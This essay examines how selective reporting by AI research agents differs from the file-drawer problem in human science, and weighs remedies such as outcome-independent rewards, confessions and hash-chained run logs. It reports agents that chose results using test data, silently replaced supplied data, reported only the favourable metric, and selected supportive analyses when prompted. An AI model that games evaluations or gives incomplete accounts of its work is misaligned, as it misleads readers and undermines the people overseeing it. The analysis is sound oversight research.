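# Where the file-drawer analogy between human scientists and AI research agents breaks down

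## How the file drawer works in human science

The file drawer problem is the distortion of a scientific literature that occurs when researchers report the studies that found something and leave out the rest. The unreported studies are the file drawer. A study has a null result when its data don't give sufficient evidence of the effect it tested for, such as the effect of a drug, a message or a teaching method. Null results go unreported far more often than positive ones. Selective reporting means deciding whether to report a result based on its direction or appeal. Scientists have developed remedies for this, from public registries to repeat experiments. AI systems can now run experiments and write them up, and they can also leave results out, so it is natural to consider the same remedies for them. Whether those would work depends on how the human file drawer fills and on the assumptions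 behind each remedy.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), where he described an extreme case. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So if a field studies only effects that do not exist, about 5 studies in 100 will still produce false positives. If journals publish those 5 and the other 95 stay in file drawers, every published paper will wrongly report a real effect. Rosenthal did not claim that this described psychology, and he gave a procedure for computing how many unpublished null results a published conclusion could withstand.

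### From the experiment to the reader

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, give an example of an ordinary null result. A researcher expected people to believe a factual claim more readily if they heard that someone had made it in testimony. Hearing this made little difference, and the researcher introduced the finding in a summary with the word "Regrettably".

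A funder may turn down a study like that one at the start, but only before there are any data, so the result cannot influence the decision. The first person who can drop the study because of its result is the researcher who has just analysed it. Writing a paper is a lot of work, people outside the team usually don't know what the data showed, and there are other projects to get on with, so the researcher can keep putting it off without ever deciding to suppress the result.

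For researchers who do want to publish, the next obstacle is what they expect of journals. *The state of null results*, a white paper on a survey of more than 11,000 researchers by the scientific publisher Springer Nature, reports that 98% recognise the value of sharing null results. The survey also asked about obstacles among people who had null results, thought them important to share and had not yet tried to publish them in a journal. According to *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, 69% of this group were concerned that journals were unlikely to accept such results, 52% did not know where to send them, and 25% thought that their co-authors or research group would not wish to share them.

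Editors and reviewers may then reject a null result simply because they prefer positive findings. They may also have a good reason to reject it, since a study with too few participants will often find nothing even when the effect is real. Even in a published paper, authors can put null results in an appendix and lead the abstract with whatever reached significance, and many readers never get beyond the abstract.

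### Three attempts to measure the drawer

Counting the studies in a file drawer requires a list made before the results came in. Franco and colleagues found such a list at Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, reviewers vet the proposals, and TESS requires each study to have adequate statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). These checks make it hard to dismiss the unpublished studies as the bad ones.

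The team took the 249 studies from 2002 to 2012, searched for publications and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies of which it found no trace. That gave the team 221 usable cases. It sorted the results into strong, mixed and null by the researchers' own descriptions and did not reanalyse the data, reasoning that researchers decide whether to write up a result based on their own view of it.

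| What happened to the study | Null results (48 studies) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors never wrote it up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| The authors wrote it up but did not publish it | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| A journal published it | 21% | 49% | 62% |

About one in five null results reached print, compared with about three in five strong results. Most of that gap arose before any editor saw a paper. Journals published 10 of the 17 null studies that researchers wrote up (59%) and 56 of the 87 strong ones (64%). Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between results and publication among these written-up studies.

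Journals may still be partly responsible. Seventeen papers is a small sample, and these were presumably the null results that their authors thought most worth writing up. Researchers who expect editors to reject null results may also never submit them. The team had detailed replies from 26 researchers who had not written up a null study. Fifteen had given up because they believed that null results have no publication potential, even when they found the result interesting. Nine had given the study a lower priority and turned to other projects. The remaining two had left the better dataset unpublished and eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples (people who are easy to recruit).

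Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, followed later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but much less so than in the decade before. Their working paper on TESS applicants, *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023), reports that significance made no difference to publication once an author had submitted a manuscript.

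Drug regulators hold another complete list of studies. A company that asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug must submit all its studies of the drug's safety and efficacy, whether or not it publishes them. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and compared the outcomes with those in matching publications. According to a news account, *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect*, 94% of the studies in the published literature were positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. Of the 36 studies that were not positive, three were plainly reported as unsuccessful, and the other 33 were either never published or published with a spin that made them seem positive.

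The comparison cannot show whether the companies held the missing trials back or the journals refused them. It does reveal null results that were published as successes, which a count of missing papers would miss. These mislead readers at least as much as unpublished null results do.

Both studies cover areas where someone had the full list. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, tried to estimate the size of the problem across a whole discipline without such a list. They first tested a language model's accuracy against that of trained graduate students, then used it to extract the results reported in the abstracts of 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals. Among the 39,820 articles with statistical analyses, 94% of abstracts mentioned at least one significant result and 1.7% mentioned only null ones.

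Is 1.7% low? That depends on how many null results one should expect. Let π be the share of tests that look for an effect that really exists, φ the statistical power, and α the false positive rate. The expected share of null results is then

1 − πφ − (1 − π)α.

Briggs and colleagues set π at 0.75, which they regard as generous to their colleagues, take φ = 0.25 from earlier work on the discipline, and use the conventional α = 0.05. These values give each test a 0.80 probability of a null result. A study with five independent tests would therefore get null results on all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To match the published abstracts, such a study can have only about a 4% chance of being published with an abstract that mentions any of its null results. Over a range of assumptions, significant results come out ten to a hundred times more likely than null ones to enter the published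 record.

The newer estimate is much harsher than the one in five from TESS, though the two numbers measure different things. TESS studies have better power than most, and Franco's team counted any journal article, while the newer estimate counts only what authors chose to put in the abstract. The newer estimate also depends on an assumed level of power and combines every process that reduces the number of null results. Some of these processes are not file drawers in the strict sense. A researcher who reanalyses one dataset until something crosses the significance threshold, for example, turns a null result into a positive one rather than hiding it. The direction of the finding seems safe, since even the generous assumptions leave at least a tenfold gap, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

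### Who the missing studies mislead

A reader who knows about the file drawer could discount what journals publish. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (Heesen and Bright, 2025) works out when that is good enough. In its model, a reader wants to learn the size of an effect. Each study's estimate is drawn from a bell curve centered on the true value, and journals publish the study only if the estimate is far enough from zero. A naive reader treats every published estimate as an ordinary draw from the curve, so as studies accumulate, her belief settles on a value too far from zero. An informed reader calculates how probable each estimate is given that it was published. This gives more weight to the possibility that the true effect is near zero, and her belief converges on the true value.

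If a true effect equals one standard error, the typical scatter of an estimate, about 17 studies in 100 will clear the usual threshold for significance. Their estimates will average about two and a half times the true effect.

Heesen and Bright prove that an informed reader is sometimes better off with a publication filter in place. Suppose she only needs to know whether the effect is positive or negative, and each study takes time to read. If the threshold for publication is strict enough, she gets the most informative study and doesn't have to read the others. Heesen and Bright admit that this case is contrived. When the reader has to estimate the size of the effect and reading takes a realistic amount of time, they find that publishing everything is generally better for her, and that the naive reader gains the most.

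Their argument for remedies therefore depends on who reads the research. Science benefits the public largely through what they call go-betweens, such as journalists, civil servants and consultants, and most of these people don't know how results get selected for print. On this view, scientists should accept remedies like mandatory preregistration even if they would gain little from them personally. The two philosophers say they have made a case but not settled the policy, since their models leave out side effects and much of the cost. In the model, the informed reader can correct for the filter because she knows what it is. She may also be able to infer it from the pattern of published effects, but only if she has a good number of them.

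### The remedies and what they assume

A registry is a public list on which researchers enter a study at the outset, so that others can find out that it exists. Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan of hypotheses and analyses before the results are known. A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts or rejects based on its plan, before there are results. Statistical corrections adjust a published estimate, or the standard of evidence, to allow for results that may be missing. Replication tests the same claim with new data or a newly built experiment. Reproduction, a weaker check, means running the same code on the same data to see whether the same numbers come out. Sanctions penalize researchers who leave their results unreported. Franco and colleagues suggest that funding agencies could penalize investigators who do not write up their studies, and Stanford GSB's *Neil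 Malhotra* (2014), an article about their work, mentions sanctions for researchers who fail to register null findings.

All of these developed around human scientists. An AI research agent is a language-model system that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. The model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, executes its code and stores its files. The operator is the person or organisation that launches the agent and decides which of its outputs to release. A run is one execution of an experiment, whether it finished, crashed or stopped early. The run log is the stored record of the agent's messages, code, results and tool calls (its requests to use software).

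Suppose an operator asks an agent whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. The agent tries forty versions overnight, one beats the old method, and the agent reports only that one. The thirty-nine unreported runs look a lot like the studies in Rosenthal's file drawer. But the harness may have stored all thirty-nine, and the agent didn't need to fear rejection by an editor to leave them out.

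The human remedies rest on four assumptions, which people seldom state because they hold well enough among humans. The first is that whoever selects the results has a career that depends on publishing. Most of the researchers who told Franco's team why they had dropped a null result said they didn't expect to get it published. The same concern for publication makes registered reports attractive to researchers and gives them a reason to fear sanctions.

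The second assumption is that the record is private. Notebooks and data files stay with the researcher, and outsiders learn of an unreported study only if an institution had the researcher declare it beforehand. TESS and the FDA were so useful for measuring the file drawer because they are exceptions, and registries try to make such declarations general practice.

Experiments are also assumed to be expensive. At the 5% level, it takes about 20 studies of a nonexistent effect, on average, to get one false positive, and few laboratories can afford 20 full studies for one paper. Cost therefore roughly limits how many failures can lie behind a published success, and readers need some idea of that number to correct for the unpublished failures.

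The last assumption is that other researchers can check a result. A false positive does the most harm while nobody repeats the experiment. Replication requires researchers who collect their own data, make different mistakes from the first team, and have the time and a reason to try.

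## What makes an agent report selectively: rewards and instructions instead of careers

An AI research agent has no job to keep and no publication list, so it can't drop a null result for the reason most of Franco's researchers gave, which was that no journal would take it. Three other things could lead it to leave results out. Developers score a model's behaviour during training, and this training reward may favour reports that mention no failures. The harness of a research system often gives candidate results a score, here called a selection score, while the system works, and carries the best one forward. The operator may also ask for a positive finding.

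A training reward, a selection score and an instruction can all produce the same one-sided report, but different people control them. The developer has to retrain the model to change the reward. Whoever maintains the harness can change the score without retraining, and the operator can rewrite the instruction in a minute.

### A grader who sees only the report

In the later stages of training, a model typically produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

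Suppose the training tasks include the image classifier from earlier, where one version in forty beats the old method. One report says that the new method improves accuracy by two points. Another gives the same result and adds that the other thirty-nine versions failed, so the gain may be luck. A grader with the run log would mark the first report down, but one who sees only the reports can't tell that it leaves anything out, and it looks like the stronger work. If such graders prefer it even slightly more often than not, training will make reports like it more common. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because reports that omit the failures score better whatever the reason for the omission.

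Asking the model how many versions it tried doesn't help the grader much, because the model can give any number and the grader can't check it.

This link from training reward to omission is inferred and has not been demonstrated. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one on its reports alone and the other on its reports together with the run logs. It would then count what each leaves out. An experiment on a finished model can't replace this test, because the developer has already fixed the reward. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) cites some indirect support from earlier work, in which language models adopted their users' framings and exploited flaws in how their work was scored. Leaving out failed runs to get a better score would be another exploit of this kind. But this evidence falls far short of showing that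 a particular agent left out particular runs because of its training.

### A selection score that includes the test results

The evidence on selection scores is more direct. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine learning project from a task description to a finished paper.

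Machine learning researchers divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for one final measurement. If they choose between versions by test score, they favour whichever version happened to do well on the test data, and the score they report will be too high.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems choose in this way. They invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that the puzzle could not have appeared in the underlying models' training data. They had the systems run full research projects on it and log every trial. From each of 20 projects they took five candidate results that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they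 reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They had each system select a candidate from each version ten times per project, for 200 trials per condition, and recorded its choices.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
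|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the inversion, the top candidate lost almost half its share in Agent Laboratory and more than half in AI Scientist v2, which picked the bottom candidate in nearly half of the trials. The selection score therefore depended on the test data, since the inversion would otherwise have made no difference. Agent Laboratory gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, while AI Scientist v2 considers all the candidates together and picks one, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap between the two systems.

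The inverted sets are artificial. A candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test looks overfitted (too closely tailored to the data it was built on), and a careful human might hesitate over it too. In an ordinary project, the candidates that do best in validation tend to do well on the test, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how inflated the systems' published numbers are. It does show that test results influence which candidate the systems carry forward, which is a form of selective reporting.

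It is not evidence about training, though. The selection score could depend on the test results because the harness supplied them. A developer can prevent this by removing the results from the score's input, without changing the model. Human researchers have no equally simple fix, because they can't unsee results they have already seen.

Other experiments in the same study found omissions that fit the file drawer less well. Luo's team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that honest accuracy could not exceed about 80% or 70%, and told neither system. AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had generated itself, and the papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The reason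 recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick routes to high scores, but they did not test this.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower than the other. When the task description listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower one. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both, but in three runs it reported only the higher one. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. A researcher worried about their career would be unlikely to let the order of a list decide which number to publish. An agent's report can therefore be incomplete for reasons unrelated to the result, and a remedy aimed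 at motives would miss those cases.

### What the operator asks for

An instruction is the easiest cause to test, because an experimenter can change it without changing the model or the harness. According to the PyPI page for *p-hacking-skills*, a software tool for measuring selective reporting, Asher and colleagues (2026) tested requests for such reporting in 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers with null results. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when asked to estimate an upper bound by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant one.

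The tool's developers argue that the agent shouldn't refuse the second request either. They think it should compute the upper bound, label it as the maximum of a search and report the search. That seems right, because trying many approaches is legitimate and the harm comes from presenting the best result as if it came from the only approach tried. An agent that has learned to refuse requests that sound like misconduct may still not have learned to report the search.

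Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much instructions can change an agent's conclusions. They gave two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5), international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis on the same data, and few had found support for it. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. In the second, the researchers told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. In the third, the confirmatory prompt, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

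| Prompt | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The average share of a run's estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change well within the margin of error. A typical run produced about 50 estimates, most of them null, so Claude Code had many to choose from when writing its conclusion.

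Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to plans that lacked a decision rule, which states what would count as support (for instance, four of six coefficients negative and significant). Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in a finding of support.

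Their own counts suggest that this is only a partial explanation. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support, since both verdicts of support came from runs without one. Under the confirmatory prompt, at least six of the eight runs with a rule found support, since only two runs in all failed to. The team says three runs bent their criteria, but others had a rule, did not visibly soften it and still reached the requested verdict. Writing down a rule in advance did not stop most of these runs from reaching the answer the operator had asked for.

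The stated belief had little effect by comparison. The small rise in verdicts of support is within sampling noise, and the average estimates barely changed. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) defines integrity as the stability of a model's conclusions under analytically irrelevant cues, and both agents did fairly well by that standard. The human teams did slightly worse, since those that favoured tighter immigration policy produced estimates a little further in the hypothesised direction than neutral teams did. Unlike the people working with the same data, an agent could ignore a conviction assigned to it and still follow an order to select.

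Less explicit instructions can also lead agents to report selectively. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would come out significant 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Many operators would probably type something similar without thinking of it as a request to report selectively.

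Prompt wording can't explain why one agent reported significant results in 54% of cases and another in 98%, or why the confirmatory prompt moved Claude Code by 80 percentage points and Codex by 10. These differences must come from the models or their harnesses. Training is an obvious candidate, but Claude Code and Codex differ in both model and harness, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

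Gunsilius and colleagues also have a way to measure selection without knowing its cause. They reset the agent, run it again with the same prompt on many subsamples of the data, and record how often it picks the analysis it originally reported. They then divide how often it picks that analysis when the result looks at least as favourable as the original by how often it picks it overall. A ratio of 1 means that the results had no influence on the choice. The ordinary p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one reported if there is no effect. By Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the ratio gives that chance given that the agent chose to report the analysis. With a ratio of 2, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant.

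This correction is new because human researchers can't be reset. It requires many extra runs, and it assumes that the agent behaves stably and that the operator chose the prompt without looking at the data. If the operator reads the results and keeps revising the prompt until a finding appears, the operator is doing the selecting, and replaying the agent won't reveal it.

Operators can also select which results to report after the agent has finished. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The developers of AI Scientist v2, by contrast, disclosed that they had submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, of which one scored above the acceptance threshold. A reader who didn't know how many had been submitted could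 conclude very little from that one success.

Careers still matter here, because the person instructing an agent may well have one at stake even though the agent does not. Luo and colleagues warn that unscrupulous researchers now have an incentive to flood peer review with questionable AI-generated papers under their own names. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how models respond to requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. Grok-4 resisted some requests at first, but in one instance it went along with a request for a machine learning paper with made-up benchmark results.

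### Agents that reported their failures

If agents were simply drawn to positive results, they should hide their failures even when nobody tells them what to find. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a good opportunity to do that, using the central questions of two machine learning papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits to produce an answer in a paper worthy of a top conference. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

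The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors and then rejected them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and their final papers presented negative results as the findings. Human researchers who expect papers with null results to be rejected would have been under pressure to leave those results out.

The papers were still bad, and reviewers gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had rejected their hypotheses based on underpowered experiments with small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and the experiment would detect a real effect 25% of the time. The experiment comes out null in 95% of cases if the hypothesis is false and in 75% of cases if it is true. A null result therefore raises the probability that the hypothesis is false only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95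 + 0.75), or about 56%. With 90% power, the same result would raise it to about 90%. A paper that presents the weaker experiment as a refutation misleads its readers, even if it leaves nothing out.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction, and both runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, they saw nearly all the same failings.

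Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The study still counts against the idea that agents generally favour positive findings. The weakness here looks more like poor judgement about how much evidence a conclusion needs.

### When leaving a result out pays

A simple model helps to sort the remedies. Let d be the extra approval that a report gains by leaving out its failures, q the probability that the grader detects the omission, and L the penalty if that happens. Leaving the failures out changes the expected score by d − qL, so omission pays when

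d > qL.

If d = 0.2 and L = 1, the grader has to catch more than 20% of omissions for honest reporting to score better. If L is only 0.1, omitting results scores better even when the grader catches every omission. If the grader sees only the report, q is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

Graders also penalize some complete reports. If this happens with probability f, omission raises the agent's expected reward when d > (q − f)L. With the same d and L and a false alarm rate of 15%, the grader has to catch more than 35% of omissions to deter them. A grader that penalizes half of all reports regardless of their contents doesn't deter omission, because q and f are equal.

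The model treats omission as a choice made by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Human researchers may do something like that, but training does not require it, because the algorithm strengthens whatever scored better on average. The inequality then describes the direction in which training shifts behavior, provided that the penalty is part of the training reward, which most human sanctions are not.

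### What human sanctions can still reach

Papers are retracted after publication, often years later, when the training that shaped the agent is already over, so a retraction adds nothing to q or L in the training reward. Reputation has the same problem. In the experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues, each run started with no memory of earlier runs, so a run that cut corners did not leave the next one with a reputation to repair. A developer could collect retractions and train the next model on them, but they would then affect its behavior only through the new reward.

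Operators do have reputations, and many have funders. Someone who loses a grant for concealing an agent's failed runs has a reason to ask for complete reports next time. Sanctions can therefore still deter the person who instructs the agent and decides what to release. But they depend on detection, and the probability of detection, q, is low for outsiders who see only the paper. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor recognised selective reporting much better when it also had the logs and code.

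Career reforms, such as giving researchers credit for well-conducted null results in hiring and promotion, reduce d for humans. They can affect agents only by changing what operators ask them to do, but that effect could be large. Claude Code found support in 18 of 20 runs when the prompt asked it to select favourable results and in 2 of 20 when the prompt was neutral. An operator who could get equal credit for either answer would have less reason to ask for favourable results. For Codex, the same change of prompt made a difference of only two runs in 20, so the benefit would depend heavily on the agent.

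Journals for null results would ease researchers' fear of rejection, which agents don't have. An agent can write up all thirty-nine failed versions of the classifier for very little money, and the operator decides whether to publish the write-up. These journals would still be useful to operators who want to publish such results, but they would also attract large numbers of cheap null results. If those resembled the ones in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, many would be too weak to mean anything, so the journals would have to check statistical power at least as carefully as ordinary journals check novelty.

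### Changing the reward

Developers can change the training reward directly. One option is to have the grader score the question, the design and the care taken, regardless of the result. Registered reports do something similar for human authors. If the scores really don't depend on the result, the part of d that comes from a preference for positive findings disappears.

Some of d may remain, because a report on one clean experiment is easier to read than a report on forty messy ones, and a grader may prefer it even when both reach the same conclusion. Rewarding null results as such would be worse, because the easiest way to get one is to run an experiment too small to detect anything. An outcome-independent reward therefore has to include statistical power and completeness, and the grader can check completeness only against the run log.

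Developers can also leave the main report alone and ask the agent for a second account of what it did, an idea OpenAI has worked on under the name "confessions". The developer rewards the confession separately, for honesty, and an admission in it doesn't reduce the agent's reward on the main task. Suppose the agent gained 0.2 in reward by leaving out thirty-nine failed versions. If admitting this took the 0.2 away, training would discourage admissions. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the 0.2 and gets more reward for confessing.

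A confession doesn't make the report more complete. The agent still has an incentive to omit information, and what it omits is now in a second document that the operator can release or keep private. The confession is most useful to an operator who wants to know what happened, but it is of little use to a journal's readers if the operator withholds it.

The confession also needs a grader, so the original problem can come back. If the grader judges honesty by how candid the text sounds, training may only teach the model to sound candid. The model might admit to a small sample or an untested assumption, which carries no penalty, and still not mention the thirty-nine failed versions.

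Existing agents sometimes behave in ways that would fool such a grader, though nobody has shown that training on confessions causes this. In the immigration data, which Gunsilius and colleagues also used, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose an analysis to report 2.42 times as often when the analysis was significant. Other agents corrected their results for the number of analyses they had considered, but this did not fix the error rates, because the agents had already seen the data when they decided which analyses to count. A milder case is the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, in which agents acknowledged problems in caveats but did not fix them.

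A grader can judge a confession better by checking its specific claims against the run log than by relying on its tone, which might reassure a reader who had only the text. If the confession states that the agent tried three versions of the classifier but the log records forty, the confession earns no reward. This check is reliable only if the log is accurate and complete.

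## What a complete run log contains and where it ends

The scientist who keeps a laboratory notebook usually also decides what to publish. She chooses what to write down, often after seeing how the experiment went, and may never record a failed attempt. An outsider reading the notebook can't tell whether a missing experiment was never done or just never recorded.

A harness can log an agent's runs without the model's help, so the model that selects the results doesn't also write the record. The agent's requests to run scripts go through the harness, which can store each request before the script starts and the output before the agent reads it. An agent that tries forty versions of an image classifier then leaves forty entries, even if its report mentions only one. But the operator owns the harness and the disk, so readers still depend on the operator to keep the log intact and release it.

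### What each layer exposes

The first layer is the messages, which contain the operator's instructions, the model's replies and any reasoning it writes out. A paper produced under the confirmatory prompt of Alizadeh and colleagues may not mention that someone asked for favourable results, but the first message in the log would contain that request. The order of the messages also lets a reader see whether the agent chose its measure of success before or after it saw the numbers.

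Tool calls record what the agent did, which may differ from what it wrote. A report might describe one evaluation on the test data when the tool calls show twelve. It might also describe a comparison that has no matching tool call because the agent never ran it.

The third layer is the code as it stood at each run. A report normally describes the final script, but earlier runs may have tested a different method or used different data. Code can also reveal problems that nobody mentioned. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025) inspected the code behind a paper their system had written and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, enough to put the results in doubt.

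Result files hold the raw numbers from each run, so readers can see what the report left out about the runs it mentions, such as a second measure or an unlucky random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Agent Laboratory reported only the first of two accuracy measures. A result file with both would have shown the omission.

None of these layers reliably shows that a whole run is missing. If someone deletes the script, output and results of run 17, the other thirty-nine runs still look complete. The last layer, a list of launched runs, makes such a deletion detectable. The harness numbers each run when it starts, before its result is known, so a missing number needs an explanation. The list also gives the run count, the number of runs from which the agent chose the reported results.

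AI Scientist v2 already stores most of this for each experiment: the plan, the script, any error message, the running time, the measurements and a final status. However, the system marks an experiment "buggy" not only if the code crashes, but also if the code works and a second model flags a problem in the figures, such as a missing legend. Someone who excluded all buggy runs as technical failures could therefore discard completed experiments with usable results.

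### How chained hashes reveal a deletion

An append-only log allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Software enforces this rule, so an operator who controls the software can get around it. Chained hashes let an outsider detect such changes afterwards.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, the hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a different text with that hash is practically impossible. Let eᵢ be the text of entry i and H the hash function. For each new entry the harness computes

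hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

so that every hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it, and therefore on all earlier entries.

Suppose entry 17 of a 200-entry log records a failed run, and the operator sends the log's last hash, h₂₀₀, to a journal. If the operator later deletes entry 17, the stored hash of entry 18 no longer matches the entries before it. The operator can repair this by recomputing every hash from that point on, which takes a fraction of a second. The log is then consistent again, so checking the chain alone would not reveal the deletion. The journal can still detect it because the log's new last hash differs from h₂₀₀.

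An operator who deposits a hash once a day has up to a day to remove a bad run and rebuild the chain, and one who deposits a hash only when submitting the paper can remove every bad run from the log first. The safest arrangement is for the harness to deposit a hash automatically whenever it launches a run. This adds very little overhead, since the hash stays the same length however long the log gets, and it doesn't disclose what the log contains.

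Git, the version control software most programmers use, chains its saved versions in much the same way. Users can rewrite a project's history, but anyone else who kept an earlier copy can see that it changed.

Hashes cannot reveal an unlogged run. If the operator switches logging off for an hour or runs the script on another machine, the log has no entry for that run and every hash still checks out. A harness that writes false numbers also produces a valid chain. An intact chain with outside deposits shows that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit. Whether the log is complete depends on whether the agent could run experiments without logging them.

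### Accounting for forty runs

A reader can check an agent's report against a list of launched runs. Suppose the harness launched 40 runs, of which 31 finished, 6 crashed and 3 stopped early. If the agent reported 5, the reader can see that 35 were left out.

| Outcome | Runs | What the reader needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and reported | 5 | Results that match the report |
| Finished but not reported | 26 | The results, and why the report omits them |
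| Crashed | 6 | The error message, and any later run that repaired it |
| Stopped early | 3 | Who or what stopped the run, why, and the latest result at that point |
| Launched | 40 | |

Someone reading the log can first check that the outcomes add up to the number of launches (31 + 6 + 3 = 40), then look at the 26 finished runs that the report leaves out. Some omissions may be harmless, such as short trials to see whether the code works. But if the five reported runs all beat the old method and the other 26 did not, the success rate among finished runs is 5 in 31, or 16%, while the report shows five successes out of five.

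Crashes usually provide little evidence about the hypothesis, but there are exceptions. If a training method makes the numbers grow until the program fails, that is an unfavourable result for the method. Repairs also make experiments harder to count. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of The AI Scientist that makes up to four further attempts at an experiment after an error. Six crashes might therefore come from six experiments or from two, so the log has to link each repaired run to the one it replaced.

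Stopped runs are easier to abuse. If a journal required authors to report every finished run, an agent or operator could watch the results come in and stop each of the 26 losing runs shortly before the end. Only the five successful runs would finish, and the same one-sided report would comply with the rule. The log would still contain 40 launches, but unless it recorded why each run stopped, a reader couldn't tell these stops from power cuts.

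When a run stops, the log should record why, and the harness should write as much of that entry as it can. A fixed time limit is a fairly safe reason to stop, provided that it applies to the old method as well. Even then, a slow new method will hit the limit more often than a fast old one, and those stops count against the new method if speed matters. If the agent stopped a run because the result looked unpromising, the reader should treat the run as a probable failure.

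An agent can also change what it is testing after a run stops. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce machine learning papers. In one, the agent was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. Training hit time limits with 1% of the steps done, and the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler approach. A log entry that gave "time limit" as the reason for stopping would be true, but a reader would need the code versions to discover that the next run no longer tested the original idea.

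### What research systems disclose now

Few developers release enough about their systems for this kind of check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, screened 125 publications on automated research and examined what the developers of 24 working systems had made public.

| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
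| Number of attempts and how they selected results | 16 (67%) |
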